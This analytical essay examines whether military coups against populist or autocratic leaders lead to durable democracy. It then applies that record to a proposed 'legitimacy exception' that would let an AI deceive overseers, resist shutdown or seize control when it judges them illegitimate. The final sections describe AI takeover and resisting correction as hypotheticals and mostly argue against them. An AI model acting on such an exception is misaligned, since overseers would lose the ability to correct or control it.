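In Turkey, a small group of officers tried to overthrow President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan in July 2016. He went on live television to urge his supporters to go into the streets, and more than 250 people died resisting the coup. The government declared a state of emergency, and the following year a referendum replaced the parliamentary system with a powerful presidency.

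Baykan and colleagues conclude that these coups failed to defeat populism and made democracy weaker. The coups seemed to confirm the populists' story that an elite was conspiring against the people, and they discredited opponents who had been using legal means. Populism later survived in Bolivia too, where Evo Morales's party won the election of October 2020, eleven months after he had resigned under pressure from the army.

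The study proposes a hypothesis but does not test it, as its authors say. It includes no case in which a coup permanently defeated a populist, although it mentions that generals achieved something similar against the left in Chile in 1973. It also does not compare its cases with populist governments that faced no coup. Chávez and Erdoğan were already weakening the checks on their power, so some of what followed would probably have happened anyway. The evidence is stronger on the narrower point that plotters misjudge these leaders' support. The plotters assumed that voters backed the populists only for handouts, and in Venezuela and Turkey that mistake helped to defeat the coups within days.

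### Economic results

Supporters of a coup often say that it will end a crisis and allow unpopular but necessary reforms. The economist Meyersson tested this by comparing countries where a coup succeeded with countries where one failed. Comparing countries that had coups with those that didn't would be misleading, because countries that have coups are usually poorer and less stable. Countries where plotters attempted a coup are more alike, and small accidents can decide whether the attempt succeeds. Plotters in Chile in 1973 reportedly cut the phone lines of a loyal admiral. After King Juan Carlos publicly denounced the 1981 coup attempt in Spain, one conspirator reportedly said that next time they should cut the King's phone line.

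Meyersson studied coup attempts between 1955 and 2001 and measured the growth of income per head from the year before each attempt to ten years after it. He counted a country as democratic if it had been a full democracy for at least one of the previous five years. His sample included 98 attempts in 35 democratic countries. In the table, a log point is roughly one percent.

| Effect of a successful coup | Democratic countries | Autocratic countries |
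|---|---|---|
| Growth over the period, compared with failed coups, few controls | −8.5 log points | +2.4 log points |
| The same, with all controls | −14.2 log points | +8.2 log points |
| Long-run income, comparing each country before and after an attempt | −12% to −16% | Close to zero |

With all controls, a successful coup in a democracy left income per head about 13 percent lower after a decade than a failed one, which amounts to 1.3 percentage points less growth a year. The result was similar when Meyersson matched countries that had coups with similar countries that had none, but the gain from successful coups in autocracies disappeared. That gain may have arisen because failed coups against autocrats harmed the economy, making successful ones look beneficial by comparison.

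He also found no sign of the promised reforms. After coups against elected governments, financial reforms tended to be reversed, debt rose, social spending fell and severe economic crises became more likely.

The design assumes that, once the controls are in place, whether a coup succeeds is unrelated to the country's economic prospects. This may not be entirely true, because a leader who presides over a healthy economy may have more defenders. Coups would then succeed more often in weak economies, and would look harmful even if they had no effect. The definition of democracy is also loose enough to include some follow-up coups, such as Uruguay's in 1976, when the army removed a president who had already closed parliament with the army's help. But several methods with different weaknesses give similar losses for democracies, so the result is fairly convincing.

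Anyone judging a coup early could miss the losses. In democratic countries, growth was slightly higher in the year of a successful coup, perhaps because the coup ended a political crisis. The estimated effect on growth then turned negative and stayed negative through the fifteen years that Meyersson followed.

### Elected leaders who dismantle democracy

The best argument for such a coup applies when an elected leader is making himself impossible to remove. A Carnegie Endowment commentary (2013) published soon after Morsi's fall criticized leaders who "wear their perceived legitimacy as a shield" while abusing their power, and named Venezuela and Russia among its examples. On this view, a country that keeps such a leader in office because he won the last election may never have another free one. Waiting also gives him time to take over the courts and purge the army, so by the time everyone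 agrees that he is a dictator, nobody may be able to stop him.

Bermeo uses the term *executive aggrandizement* for an elected leader weakening the checks on his power one at a time by legal means. In Turkey, a 2010 referendum gave the president the power to name 14 of the 17 judges on the Constitutional Court. A 2014 law gave the justice minister more control over judicial appointments, and within six months more than 3,000 judges had lost their posts. In 2015 opposition parties together won a majority in parliament, but according to Baykan and colleagues Erdoğan delayed the formation of a coalition, and his party regained its majority in a new election. The plotters of the 2016 coup attempt said they were acting against an "autocracy based on fear". They were partly right about where the country was heading, but their coup attempt helped move it in that direction.

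Bermeo gives several reasons why an officer who wanted to act only in the right cases would find them hard to recognise. Established democracies also change their election and media laws, so a single change proves little. The leader usually has majority support. The institutions he attacks may not be very democratic themselves. For example, the officers who seized power in Turkey in 1960 created its Constitutional Court, and even some of Erdoğan's critics saw "a democratizing edge" in his early reforms.

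The officer would also have to predict whether the damage would last. Bermeo's examples had different outcomes. President Abdoulaye Wade of Senegal restricted protest, changed the rules of the legislature to hamper a rival and filled a new upper house with his appointees, but voters removed him in 2012. In Ecuador, Rafael Correa's party held 73 percent of the seats in the legislature, which voted in December 2015 to abolish presidential term limits, but Correa left office in 2017. At the end of 2015 Bermeo saw hopeful signs in both Ecuador and Venezuela. The Venezuelan opposition had just won a two-thirds majority in the legislature, but the government then stripped the legislature of its power.

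Even with hindsight, there is considerable debate about how far democracy has receded worldwide since the mid-2000s, or whether it has receded at all (Kaufman 2025). *When Does Backsliding Lead to Breakdown* (Cleary and Öztürk 2022) treats uncertainty about how backsliding will end as a central problem for opposition parties. Officers planning a coup face the same uncertainty, and because they plan in secret, fewer people can correct their misjudgments.

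Approval from other institutions is not a reliable test either. Bermeo observes that promissory coups often have the support of judges, legislators and large crowds. The coup in Honduras had the Supreme Court's backing, the one in Thailand had the palace's apparent approval, and the one in Egypt installed a judge as interim president and had millions of supporters in the streets.

Supporters of these coups can always argue that the alternative would have been worse. Meyersson cites Chile, where supporters said Salvador Allende would have built a regime like Castro's, and Algeria, where the army annulled a 1992 election that Islamists were winning. Nobody can check these claims, because the coups prevented the alternative from happening. Algeria then had years of civil war, so the argument holds there only if the alternative would have been worse than that war.

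An open breach of the constitution, such as closing parliament or staying in office after a term has expired, is much easier to recognise. Tandja committed one when he extended his term in Niger. But Bermeo finds that Niger was the only democracy where an elected leader carried out this kind of self-coup between 2000 and 2013. Officers who wait for such a breach will make fewer mistakes, but most leaders who dismantle democracy no longer commit one. They tilt elections in their favour long before polling day, mostly within the law. A coup against such a leader would be justified only if the officers were right that voters could not regain power without it and that the officers themselves would hand that power back.

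## How long democracies founded after coups last

Officers who remove a ruler and hand power back cannot guarantee that elected government will survive. Niger's soldiers handed power to elected presidents in 1999 and 2011. The first, Tandja, later broke the constitution, and soldiers overthrew the second president's successor, Mohamed Bazoum, in 2023. Most studies would still count both handovers as successes, because they track a country for only two or three years after a coup.

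### When the counting stops

In *It's been one year since Zimbabwe toppled Mugabe* (The Monkey Cage, 2018), Chacha and Powell looked at 232 coups since 1950 and checked every six months whether the country was democratic, but only for three years. Soldiers often govern for the first year or two, which leaves little time to see how the elected government fares. If voters choose a government in the second year and soldiers overthrow it in the fourth, the coup still counts as having led to democracy.

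Chacha and Powell found 39 coups against dictatorships based at least partly on a dominant party. Only one, Turkey's in 1960, led to democracy within three years. But the Turkish army forced an elected prime minister to resign in 1971 and seized power again in 1980, so even this coup looks less successful over a longer period.

Counting elections has the same limitation. Pacific Standard's *The Success of the Military Coup* quotes Marinov and Goemans as finding that coups since 1991 have been "far less harmful for democracy" than earlier ones. But an election within five years of a coup doesn't show whether the winner finished a term.

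Measuring outcomes soon after a coup does not always make coups look better. Beger reports on Predictive Heuristics that declines in democracy outnumber improvements by a wider margin one year after a coup than two years after. Measuring early can also miss slow transitions. But a transition ten years later is hard to credit to the coup, while a collapse after four years matters to anyone who supported the coup for the sake of democracy.

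In his Democracy Paradox interview, Michael Miller estimated that shocks such as coups raise the chance of democratization by 3 or 4 percent in the following year and perhaps 10 to 15 percent over five years, presumably meaning percentage points. He still does not recommend sponsoring coups. Doing so might make sense if the only aim were to maximize next year's number of new democracies, which he called "a terrible goal".

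### Compared with other democracies

Michael Miller says that democracies founded after shocks are of lower quality and more likely to break down, especially early on. This is partly because they tend to have weaker states and partly because the quarrels that caused the coup continue. If a general calls elections because he fears his rivals in the army, those rivals still command troops afterward and may feel more threatened than before.

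Milan Svolik reports in Good Authority's *The hunt for stable democracy* that coups against democracies are most likely in former military dictatorships, and that the risk falls considerably once a democracy has survived for some time. *Previous Military Rule and Democratic Survival* argues against treating all such dictatorships alike, because some are run by the army as an institution and others by one man. An army that governed as an institution may still be able to act together after it leaves office.

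According to Michael Miller, the most durable democracies come from what he calls *electoral continuity*, in which an established ruling party allows fair elections and later wins power under the new rules. Taiwan and South Korea are examples. He counts 37 of these transitions since 1800 and roughly 100 that followed violent shocks, including 10 that belong to both groups.

Part of the advantage of electoral continuity may come from how he identifies it. A case counts only if the old ruling party wins power after the transition, and the party has less time to do so if democracy collapses quickly. Parties that can win fair elections also tend to have governed stronger states. Both problems make it hard to tell how much of the difference in durability comes from the shock itself.

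A failure rate for post-coup democracies would mean little unless it were compared with the rate for other democracies in similar countries. The rate of democratization after coups needs a similar comparison.

Bayer, Bethke and Lambach (2016) find in *The democratic dividend of nonviolent resistance* that democracies last substantially longer if nonviolent resistance played a part in the transition. But this comparison does not separate coups from other transitions, because a coup and a protest movement can happen together, as they did in Mali in 1991.

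### Niger and Mali

Niger allows a rough comparison within one country, because its first multiparty democracy did not begin with a coup. A national conference in 1991 stripped the military president of most of his powers, and voters elected Mahamane Ousmane in 1993. He was soon deadlocked with a hostile parliament and prime minister, and Colonel Ibrahim Baré Maïnassara overthrew him in January 1996, ending a democracy that had lasted less than three years.

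Baré held a presidential election six months later, but he replaced the electoral commission during the voting and won. Amnesty International reported hundreds of arrests, beatings and mock executions around the election. In April 1999, after a court annulled local election results that favoured the opposition, soldiers shot Baré dead. Major Wanké, the commander of the presidential guard, took over and held elections that November.

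Tandja won, and voters re-elected him in 2004. Elected government lasted almost ten years, until he dissolved parliament and extended his term in 2009, but it did little to relieve poverty. According to Andrew Miller's *Debunking the Myth of the "Good" Coup d'État in Africa* (2011), Niger still ranked last on the United Nations' Human Development Index, and fewer than one in three adults could read.

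The elections after the 2010 coup brought Mahamadou Issoufou to power. His re-election in 2016 was badly flawed. His main rival, Hama Amadou, campaigned from jail, and the opposition boycotted the second round. But Issoufou left office when his second term ended, and in April 2021 Mohamed Bazoum succeeded him in Niger's first transfer of power from one elected president to another. On 26 July 2023, after a little over twelve years of elected government, the presidential guard under General Abdourahamane Tchiani arrested Bazoum. The junta blamed insecurity and poor government, but Bazoum had reportedly been planning to dismiss Tchiani.

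In Niger, the democracies that followed coups lasted much longer than the one that did not. Three cases are too few to support a general rule, but nothing in them suggests that a coup shortened the democracy that followed. They support Michael Miller's point about inherited divisions, since the presidential guard, whose commander took power in 1999, also overthrew Bazoum in 2023.

Mali is the best African case for the thesis. Amadou Toumani Touré overthrew President Moussa Traoré in 1991, after soldiers had killed many protesters, and handed power to an elected president, Alpha Oumar Konaré, the following year. Konaré was re-elected in 1997, in a vote that most of the opposition boycotted, and stepped down in 2002 after the two terms the constitution allowed. Touré, who had retired from the army, won the election to succeed him.

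Captain Amadou Sanogo led a coup against Touré in March 2012, about a month before an election in which Touré was not standing. Sanogo accused the government of mishandling a rebellion in the north. In the confusion after the coup, the rebels took the north's main cities within days. Mali had had elected government for nearly twenty years, so the fall in risk that Svolik describes had not made it safe.

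Malians elected Ibrahim Boubacar Keïta president in 2013 and re-elected him in 2018. By 2020, crowds in the capital were demanding his resignation over disputed parliamentary results, corruption and the growing insurgency. Colonels arrested him that August and installed an interim government with a civilian prime minister. In May 2021 one of the colonels, Assimi Goïta, arrested the interim president and prime minister after they dropped two of his colleagues from the cabinet, and made himself president. The elected government of 2013 to 2020 restored a system that the 2012 coup had interrupted, so it does not count in favour of that coup.

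How a democracy began is only one possible reason for its collapse. A study of the recent African coups, summarised in allAfrica's *Coups in Africa*, lists the failings of elected governments as a major factor, alongside splits in the armed forces and foreign interference. In 2020, Mali's government faced a disputed election and was losing a war, both of which would have endangered any democracy, however it began.

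### The four cases behind the post-1989 estimate

In the country comparison, the positive link between coups and democracy after 1989 comes largely from four short-lived regimes. All four gave way to democracy, but soldiers later overthrew the elected government in each country.

| Regime before democracy | Elected government took office | Reversal | How it happened | Time between them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
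| Haiti, 1988–90 | February 1991 | 30 September 1991 | General Raoul Cédras overthrew President Jean-Bertrand Aristide | Under 8 months |
| Guinea-Bissau, 2002–03 | May 2004 | 12 April 2012 | Soldiers seized power between the two rounds of a presidential election | About 8 years |
| Niger, 2010–11 | April 2011 | 26 July 2023 | The presidential guard arrested President Bazoum | About 12 years |
| Egypt, 2011–12 | June 2012 | 3 July 2013 | The army removed President Morsi | 1 year |

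It is doubtful that the coup in Haiti led to democracy. General Prosper Avril replaced another general in September 1988, and protests forced him out in March 1990. A civilian interim president, Ertha Pascal-Trouillot, then oversaw the election that Aristide won. The coup falls within the statistical window, but the protests against Avril did more to bring about the election. In 1994 an American-led intervention restored Aristide to office.

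Guinea-Bissau's 2003 coup resembles Niger's in 2010. President Kumba Yalá had won an election in 2000, but he dissolved parliament in 2002 and repeatedly postponed the vote for a new one. Soldiers removed him in September 2003, and parliamentary elections took place the following March. Eight years is a high estimate of how long the resulting democracy lasted, because soldiers murdered President João Bernardo Vieira in 2009, although his constitutional successor took office. The country returned to elected government in 2014 and had another coup in November 2025.

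These reversals do not change the estimate, because the statistical model measures whether a country becomes democratic, not how long it stays democratic. But they matter for interpreting the estimate, because counting only democracies that lasted at least five years would exclude Haiti and Egypt, leaving Guinea-Bissau and Niger.

### Andrew Miller's case against "good coups"

Andrew Miller wrote his article after crowds in Niger's capital welcomed the 2010 coup and Western newspapers asked whether it might be a good one. He accepted that a coup could lead to democracy but asked whether the democracy would last. He counted 88 successful coups in Africa up to 2008 in the Center for Systemic Peace's records. Four led to a democratic transition, while roughly five times as many lowered the country's Polity score by six points or more.

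In Sierra Leone, junior soldiers revolted in April 1968 and installed Siaka Stevens, who had won the 1967 election but been kept out of office by other officers. By 1971 Stevens had turned the government into a dictatorship with a Polity score of −6. In 1978 he banned every party but his own.

In Ghana, General Fred Akuffo took power in July 1978 and promised elections within a year. Flight Lieutenant Jerry Rawlings overthrew him in June 1979 but let the elections go ahead. Rawlings then overthrew the winner, Hilla Limann, on the last day of 1981.

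General Suwar al-Dahab removed Sudan's President Nimeiri in April 1985, during mass protests, and surprised many observers by handing power to an elected government a year later. That government could not end the civil war or repair the economy. Omar al-Bashir seized power in June 1989, and Sudan's Polity score fell from 7 to −7.

Niger after 1999 is the fourth case. By Andrew Miller's count, the four democracies lasted an average of 4.5 years. That average is misleading because Niger accounts for ten of the eighteen total years. Without Niger, the average would be less than three years.

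He concluded that no African coup had ever produced durable democratic institutions, a claim that was already too strong when he wrote it. His four cases leave out Mali's 1991 coup, which Good Authority lists as one that brought democracy. Mali's democracy was almost nineteen years old by the time he wrote. He also set a low standard for democracy, requiring only an elected civilian government and a Polity score above zero. Governments that barely meet that standard may be more likely to fail.

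He thought the prospects of Niger's 2010 coup were "bleak". The elected government that followed lasted nearly three times as long as the average he gave, but eventually fell to a coup.

Updating his figures to include Mali after 1991, Burkina Faso after 2014, Mauritania after 2005 and the three African cases in the table above gives ten democracies, which lasted between six and seven years on average. Elected leaders dismantled two of them, in Sierra Leone and in Niger in 2009, and soldiers overthrew the other eight. The list is not a complete survey, but it suggests that the main danger to an African democracy founded after a coup is another coup.

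Andrew Miller also argues that these coups failed to bring stability, because more coups and plots followed. For Ghana, he counts seven coups, coup attempts and plots before Akuffo's takeover and seven after it. Those numbers support the claim that the coup did not end the instability, but they are not evidence that it made the instability worse.

He also does not compare his cases with African democracies that began without a coup, whose records vary widely. Burundi's first democratically elected president took office in July 1993, and soldiers killed him that October. Benin, which began its transition with a national conference, had competitive elections for more than two decades. A fair comparison would need many such countries, matched to his cases on poverty and earlier coups.

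### Whether a failed democracy is still a gain

A defender of these coups can accept that the democracies were short-lived and still argue that they were better than the dictatorships they replaced. In Niger, elected presidents governed within their constitutional terms for almost 22 of the 24 years after Wanké's coup. Baré had already rigged one election, and nothing suggests that he would have allowed a fair one. The argument is even stronger for Mali, which had two decades of elected government after Traoré.

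A short-lived democracy may also make a later one more likely. Michael Miller told Democracy Paradox that countries with a history of democracy, especially a recent one, are much more likely to democratize again and to have healthy democracies when they do. People may keep their experience of parties and elections while a dictator is in power. But countries that become democracies once may have had better prospects from the start, so the pattern does not prove that the failed attempt helped.

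The argument is weaker if the democracy's collapse brings in a worse dictatorship. Al-Bashir ruled Sudan for thirty years, and the International Criminal Court issued a warrant for his arrest on charges of genocide in Darfur. Egypt had one year of elected government between Mubarak and the killings of 2013. Judging the coups of 1985 and 2011 by their results would mean including these later regimes, though the officers who led the coups did not cause everything that followed.

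Some of these dictatorships might also have ended without a coup. Nimeiri, for example, already faced mass protests when al-Dahab removed him. In Niger in 1999, there was less reason to expect democracy without a coup. Andrew Miller is right that a coup is an unreliable way to found a durable democracy, but Nigeriens would not necessarily have been better off without the one in 1999.

### The coups since 2020

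The main statistical studies end between 2008 and 2019, so their findings can be tested against the coups since 2020. Including Chad brings the table's total to eleven African coups, the same number as in *Why African Publics Turn to Military Coups* (Yekple and Mitkov, 2026). In Chad, officers installed Mahamat Déby after rebels had killed his father, President Idriss Déby. Some scholars do not count this as a coup because the president was already dead. But the constitution gave the succession to the speaker of parliament, and The Loop's *Military coups are key to understanding contemporary autocracies* treats the takeover as a coup.

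| Coup | Government removed | Election first promised for | Election held | Coup leader stood? | What became of the transition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mali, August 2020 and May 2021 | Elected, then interim | February 2022 | None | No election | Parties dissolved in May 2025; Goïta given five more years in July 2025 |
| Chad, April 2021 | Autocratic | October 2022 | May 2024 | Yes, won with 61% | Limit on presidential terms abolished in October 2025 |
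| Guinea, September 2021 | Elected president who had extended his rule | End of 2024 | December 2025 | Yes, won with about 87% | Coup leader became president for seven years |
| Sudan, October 2021 | Civilian and military interim government | July 2023 | None | No election | Civil war began in April 2023 |
| Burkina Faso, January and September 2022 | Elected, then a junta | July 2024 | None | No election | Transition extended to July 2029 |
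| Niger, July 2023 | Elected | By August 2026 | None | No election | Tchiani took a five-year term in March 2025 |
| Gabon, August 2023 | Autocratic | August 2025 | April 2025 | Yes, won with about 95% | Coup leader became president for seven years |
| Madagascar, October 2025 | Elected, in a disputed vote | By October 2027 | Still within the deadline | Undecided | Two-year transition |
| Guinea-Bissau, November 2025 | Elected, term disputed | December 2026 | Date set for 6 December 2026 | Barred by the first transition charter | One-year transition |

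None of the nine coups before 2025 had led to a transfer of power to an elected opponent of the coup leaders. Gabon held its election early, and Guinea and Chad held theirs late. In all three, the man who had taken power after the coup won easily.

These results are not directly comparable with those from the earlier period, when 40 percent of successful coups against dictatorships led to democracy. That figure excludes coups against elected governments, so the coups in Mali in 2020, Burkina Faso in January 2022 and Niger in 2023 do not belong in the comparison. The coups in Madagascar and Guinea-Bissau are too recent, and the classification of the governments they removed is debatable.

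That leaves six cases: Mali in 2021, Chad, Guinea, Sudan, Burkina Faso in September 2022, and Gabon. None became a democracy within two years. If each had a 40 percent chance, the probability that all six would fail is

0.6<sup>6</sup> ≈ 0.047,

or about 5 percent. The result therefore suggests that prospects have worsened. But the earlier rate was itself based on only about 20 coups, eight of which led to democracy. If those eight successes had fallen at random among all 26 coups, none of them would have landed in the recent six about 8 percent of the time.

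The choice of cases also matters. In Mali and Burkina Faso, officers removed interim governments that had come to power through coups only months earlier, and Sudan's generals ended a transition that was supposed to lead to elections. None of these coups removed an entrenched dictator. A stricter test would use the coups against Condé in Guinea, Bongo in Gabon, Mugabe in Zimbabwe in 2017 and al-Bashir in Sudan in 2019. None of those led to democracy either, but if each had a 40 percent chance of doing so, all four would fail 13 percent of the time.

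Zimbabwe also looked promising at first. According to The Monkey Cage, the new president, Emmerson Mnangagwa, promised "free and fair" elections, admitted more international observers than Mugabe had, and allowed a relatively peaceful campaign. But the opposition accused his party of rigging the count in the July 2018 election, and security forces killed at least six people when protesters gathered. European and American observers found that the election fell short of international standards, while the African Union's observers called it largely free and fair.

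Gabon's 2025 election was so one-sided that it hardly qualifies as democratic, but if researchers counted it, the recent tally would be one success in six. With a success rate of 40 percent, six cases would produce one success or none about 23 percent of the time, which is too often for that tally to show a change. The conclusion therefore depends heavily on how researchers classify a single election.

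The coups against elected governments have also had worse results than Bermeo's promissory coups, nearly all of which eventually led to elections. The juntas that overthrew elected presidents in Mali, Burkina Faso and Niger have given themselves long new terms without a vote. Myanmar's army overthrew an elected government in February 2021, and Democratic Erosion (2026) describes the elections that followed as tightly controlled. The junta had dissolved the National League for Democracy, which won the last free election, and imprisoned its leader, Aung San Suu Kyi.

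Weaker foreign penalties may explain part of the change. Another reason may be that rulers have less to fear from protest. Dahl et al. find that mass mobilization has had no clear effect on the removal of autocratic rulers since the Arab Spring. But the recent coups are not independent tests of either explanation, because five of the eleven took place in Mali, Burkina Faso and Niger, which are neighbours and allies fighting related insurgencies.

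When The Loop compared the coups up to 2022, it was too early to say whether the juntas in Mali, Chad, Guinea and Burkina Faso would keep executive power. Guinea's transition charter barred junta members from standing in the election, but the new constitution of September 2025 omitted the ban, and Doumbouya, who led the coup, ran three months later. Guinea-Bissau's first transition charter, published in December 2025, contained a similar ban.

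## Whether the record supports letting an AI act against overseers it judges illegitimate

The argument for a democratic coup is that an army, which normally obeys the government, should sometimes stop obeying it. People who design AI systems face a similar question. They want an AI to accept control by the people responsible for it, but they have to decide whether it should still do so if those people have no right to be in charge.

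### Corrigibility and the proposed exception

An AI system is *corrigible* if it accepts correction, retraining and shutdown by its overseers, the people responsible for it. For a model such as ChatGPT or Claude, the overseers are mainly the company that trains it and, within limits the company sets, the businesses and individuals who use it. Corrigibility matters because training is imperfect, and developers can repair the resulting mistakes only if the system lets them. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that a model can give the right answers in training for unintended reasons and then behave badly in a new situation.

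A corrigible system can refuse some of what its overseers ask, such as writing malware, and still allow its developer to switch it off.

A *legitimacy exception* would release an AI system from corrigibility when it judged its overseers illegitimate, for instance because thieves had stolen the model or an executive was using it to overthrow a government. Depending on how broad the exception was, the system could then deceive its overseers, resist shutdown, or take control itself until it could hand power to someone with a better claim. Taking control temporarily would be the closest counterpart to a democratic coup.

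The best argument for such an exception comes from the history of coups. If Portugal's captains had obeyed their orders in April 1974, the dictatorship would have lasted longer and more people would have died in its colonial wars. No mass movement was about to remove Caetano. Anyone who wants soldiers to obey unconditionally has to accept outcomes like this. Unconditional obedience from AI could do even more harm, because a dictator with a large enough AI workforce might not depend, as Caetano did, on officers who could change their minds.

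This shows that a rule of obedience sometimes has bad results, but not that a rule with an exception would do better. Every system that believed its overseers were illegitimate could use the exception, including those that were wrong. Captain Camara in Guinea and General al-Sisi in Egypt also said that the rulers they replaced had lost the right to govern.

### What developers ask of their systems

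In January 2026 Anthropic published a constitution describing the character and conduct it wants from its Claude models. It does not allow them to act against overseers they judge illegitimate. If Claude has strong evidence that someone has stolen it or is training it without authority, or that Anthropic's official processes are engaged in extreme misconduct, Anthropic wants it to stop helping and become passive. Even then, Claude should not deceive people, sabotage their work, copy itself elsewhere or resist retraining or shutdown. Anthropic concedes that this will sometimes stop Claude from doing something good, but accepts this because people cannot yet check an AI's motives and reasoning well enough to know when to trust its disobedience.

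The constitution also asks Claude to refuse to help anyone seize power illegitimately. Anthropic reasons that usurpers have always needed soldiers, officials and ordinary citizens to cooperate, and that AI could remove that need unless it refuses to help, as those people sometimes did.

An essay in Lawfare, a site about law and national security, criticizes Anthropic for keeping ultimate authority over its model while using the language of constitutions for a corporate product. This criticism also points to a problem with an exception that would let an AI act against illegitimate overseers. A government's legitimacy usually rests on an election or some other public process, but a company's authority over its model comes mainly from owning it. If "legitimate" meant "democratically chosen", the exception would apply to the company from the day it released the model, but if it meant "lawful",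 the exception would not apply to a dictator whose own laws put him in charge.

OpenAI revised its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave, on 29 October 2026. The revision adds a principle of cooperating with human monitoring, correction and shutdown, according to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (日本時事新聞, 2026). *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that models must also flag any evidence of compromised oversight and any disagreement with their overseers' decisions. It quotes a passage warning that a model undermines human agency if it privately decides "what future society should choose". A GPT model that suspects a usurper is therefore supposed to report its suspicion and not act on it alone. This works less well if the model can report only to the people it suspects.

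In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI asks its models to use good judgment in situations that instructions do not cover, while staying faithful to human intent and oversight.

The version before these changes, OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), had more specific prohibitions. Models could not adopt self-preservation or evading shutdown as a goal, or act as enforcers of law or morality, for example through whistleblowing or vigilantism. If two of the highest-ranking rules conflicted, a model was to do nothing by default. It was also to ignore moral pressure to reinterpret those rules, such as a user's warning that "1000s of people will die". Mowshowitz finds the new version similar in philosophy and practical effect, but complains that many of its new examples have obvious answers and do not teach a model what to do in hard cases.

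OpenAI explains this approach in its March 2026 article. If the company trained models to choose which instructions to obey based on its own view of what is good for society, it would be deciding moral questions on a very broad scale. The same concern applies to legitimacy, because a model learns its idea of a legitimate ruler largely from training. Letting a model act against overseers it judges illegitimate would therefore give considerable political power to whoever trained it. OpenAI also argues that greater intelligence would not solve this problem, because intelligence alone cannot settle which values should take priority when they conflict.

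*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, argues for giving AI more discretion than a rule of obedience would allow. It points out that people's reluctance to follow unethical or illegal orders has always been a check on power. Even a dictator needs soldiers and civil servants, but AI could replace them with a workforce loyal to one person. Today's military AI follows instructions and leaves questions of legality to human operators. Forethought would want fully autonomous military systems to make their own judgments and sometimes refuse an order even when a commander insists it is legal.

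Forethought admits that this would be hard to do well. A system may not know enough about the situation to tell whether an order is illegal, and in a constitutional crisis the authorities may disagree about the law. In Honduras in 2009, for example, a system that deferred to the Supreme Court would have sided with the soldiers who expelled the elected president. But Forethought asks only that the system have discretion to refuse orders.

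### Refusing and seizing power

An officer who refuses to fire on a crowd needs to judge only that the order is wrong, while one who stages a coup also needs to judge that it will succeed, that what follows will be better, and that he and his colleagues will give up power afterwards. The government can usually respond to a mistaken refusal by finding someone else or persuading the officer to change his mind, but a mistaken coup may remove the people who could have corrected him.

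Tunisia shows how much an army can contribute without taking power. Protests began in December 2010 after a street vendor, Mohamed Bouazizi, set himself on fire, and soon reached the capital. Police killed many protesters. On 14 January 2011 President Zine el-Abidine Ben Ali, who had come to power in a bloodless coup in 1987, fled to Saudi Arabia. Civilians took over the government, and Tunisians elected a constituent assembly that October. Varol credits the army with enabling the transition by refusing orders to use force against the population.

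It is less clear what the army refused to do. Varol writes that "on some accounts" the chief of staff, General Rachid Ammar, told Ben Ali he was finished. According to other accounts, Ben Ali never ordered the army to fire. If Ammar disobeyed such an order, he withheld force at a decisive moment. If the army never received one, its main contribution was not coming to Ben Ali's rescue. If Ammar told the president to go, he did more than refuse, although Powell and Thyne did not count similar advice from a Thai general in 2008 as a coup. The soldiers did not form a government in any of these accounts.

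Tunisia's democracy lasted about ten years. In July 2021 President Kais Saied suspended parliament, and soldiers kept its members out of the building. The army had stood aside in 2011, but this time it helped an elected president take extra powers, so its earlier restraint did not guarantee how it would behave in another crisis.

Some of the good that people credit to coups also came from soldiers who refused to use force. Portuguese troops would not clear the barricades for Spínola in 1974 or shoot at the northern crowds in 1975. Their refusals helped bring down first a general who wanted more power and then a government that had lost an election. Koehler and Albrecht find that uprisings are more likely to end in democracy without a coup, which fits the idea that armies do more good by standing aside. The finding does not prove that idea, because soldiers may take over mainly where the opposition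 is weak.

Refusing orders alone could not have removed Caetano in April 1974. Refusal can also do harm, as it did in November 1975, when Portugal's police and army let strikers besiege the elected assembly. An AI that ran much of an army could do far more damage by refusing. A government that depended on it would have no other soldiers to call on, so giving the AI a right to refuse would come close to giving it a veto over the government.

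### How often a good judge would be wrong

Suppose an AI has to decide whether to support a coup against a dictator, and it approves 80 percent of the coups that would lead to democracy and 20 percent of those that would not. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured how well an AI can judge a coup.

About 40 percent of successful coups against dictatorships since 1990 led to democracy within two years. Suppose an AI correctly judged 80 percent of the coups that led to democracy and 80 percent of those that didn't. Out of 100 such coups, it would approve 32 of the 40 that led to democracy and 12 of the 60 that didn't, so 73 percent of its approvals would be right. Between 1950 and 1989, only 14 percent of coups led to democracy. At that rate, the AI would approve about 11 of the 14 that led to democracy and 17 of the 86 that didn't, so only 39 percent of its approvals would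 be right.

With the same skill in both periods, the AI would be mostly right in the coups it approved in one period and mostly wrong in the other. It could not easily know which period's rate applied to a given coup. Coups since 2020 have turned out worse, so the 40 percent rate may already be out of date. For nine in ten of its approvals to be right, the AI would have to judge about 93 percent of coups correctly at the 40 percent rate and about 98 percent at the lower rate.

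More judges can make an approval more reliable, but only if they do not all make the same mistakes. Suppose three judges, each correct 80 percent of the time, must all approve a coup. The table shows how often a unanimous approval would be right.

| Who must approve | 40% of coups lead to democracy | 14% of coups lead to democracy |
|---|---|---|
| One judge | 73% | 39% |
| Three judges who err independently | 98% | 91% |
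| Three judges who give a single shared verdict half the time | 81% | 51% |
| Three identical copies with the same evidence | 73% | 39% |

Independent judges would rarely approve a coup by mistake, but they would also reject about half of the good coups. Three identical copies of a model are no better than one. Even if the copies shared a verdict only half the time, most of the benefit at the lower rate would disappear.

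Forethought expects that by 2030 AI companies could afford to run millions or billions of copies of systems that match the brain's efficiency. These copies would share the training that shaped their idea of legitimacy, though those working on different tasks would see different evidence and disagree about some things. If a model wrongly decided to overthrow a government, all its copies might join in, whereas an officer who made the same mistake might find that other officers refused to join him. Forethought recommends that governments buy military AI from several providers. This would reduce the risk, though models trained on much the same text could still share some mistakes.

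The example also begins when a coup against a dictator is already a serious option. An AI in everyday use would first have to identify the rare usurper among many legitimate overseers. Suppose that 1 overseer in 10,000 were a usurper and that the AI judged each one correctly 99 percent of the time. For every usurper it caught, it would wrongly accuse about 100 legitimate overseers. If it seized control from everyone it accused, nearly all of its targets would be legitimate. If it only stopped work and explained why, people could correct most of these errors.

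### Whether the pressures on juntas would act on an AI

Judging the old ruler correctly does little good if the new ruler stays in power. Soldiers who gave up power after a coup often did so because they needed foreign money, feared rival officers, faced hostile crowds or wanted to avoid prison. These pressures would be much weaker on an AI that had taken control.

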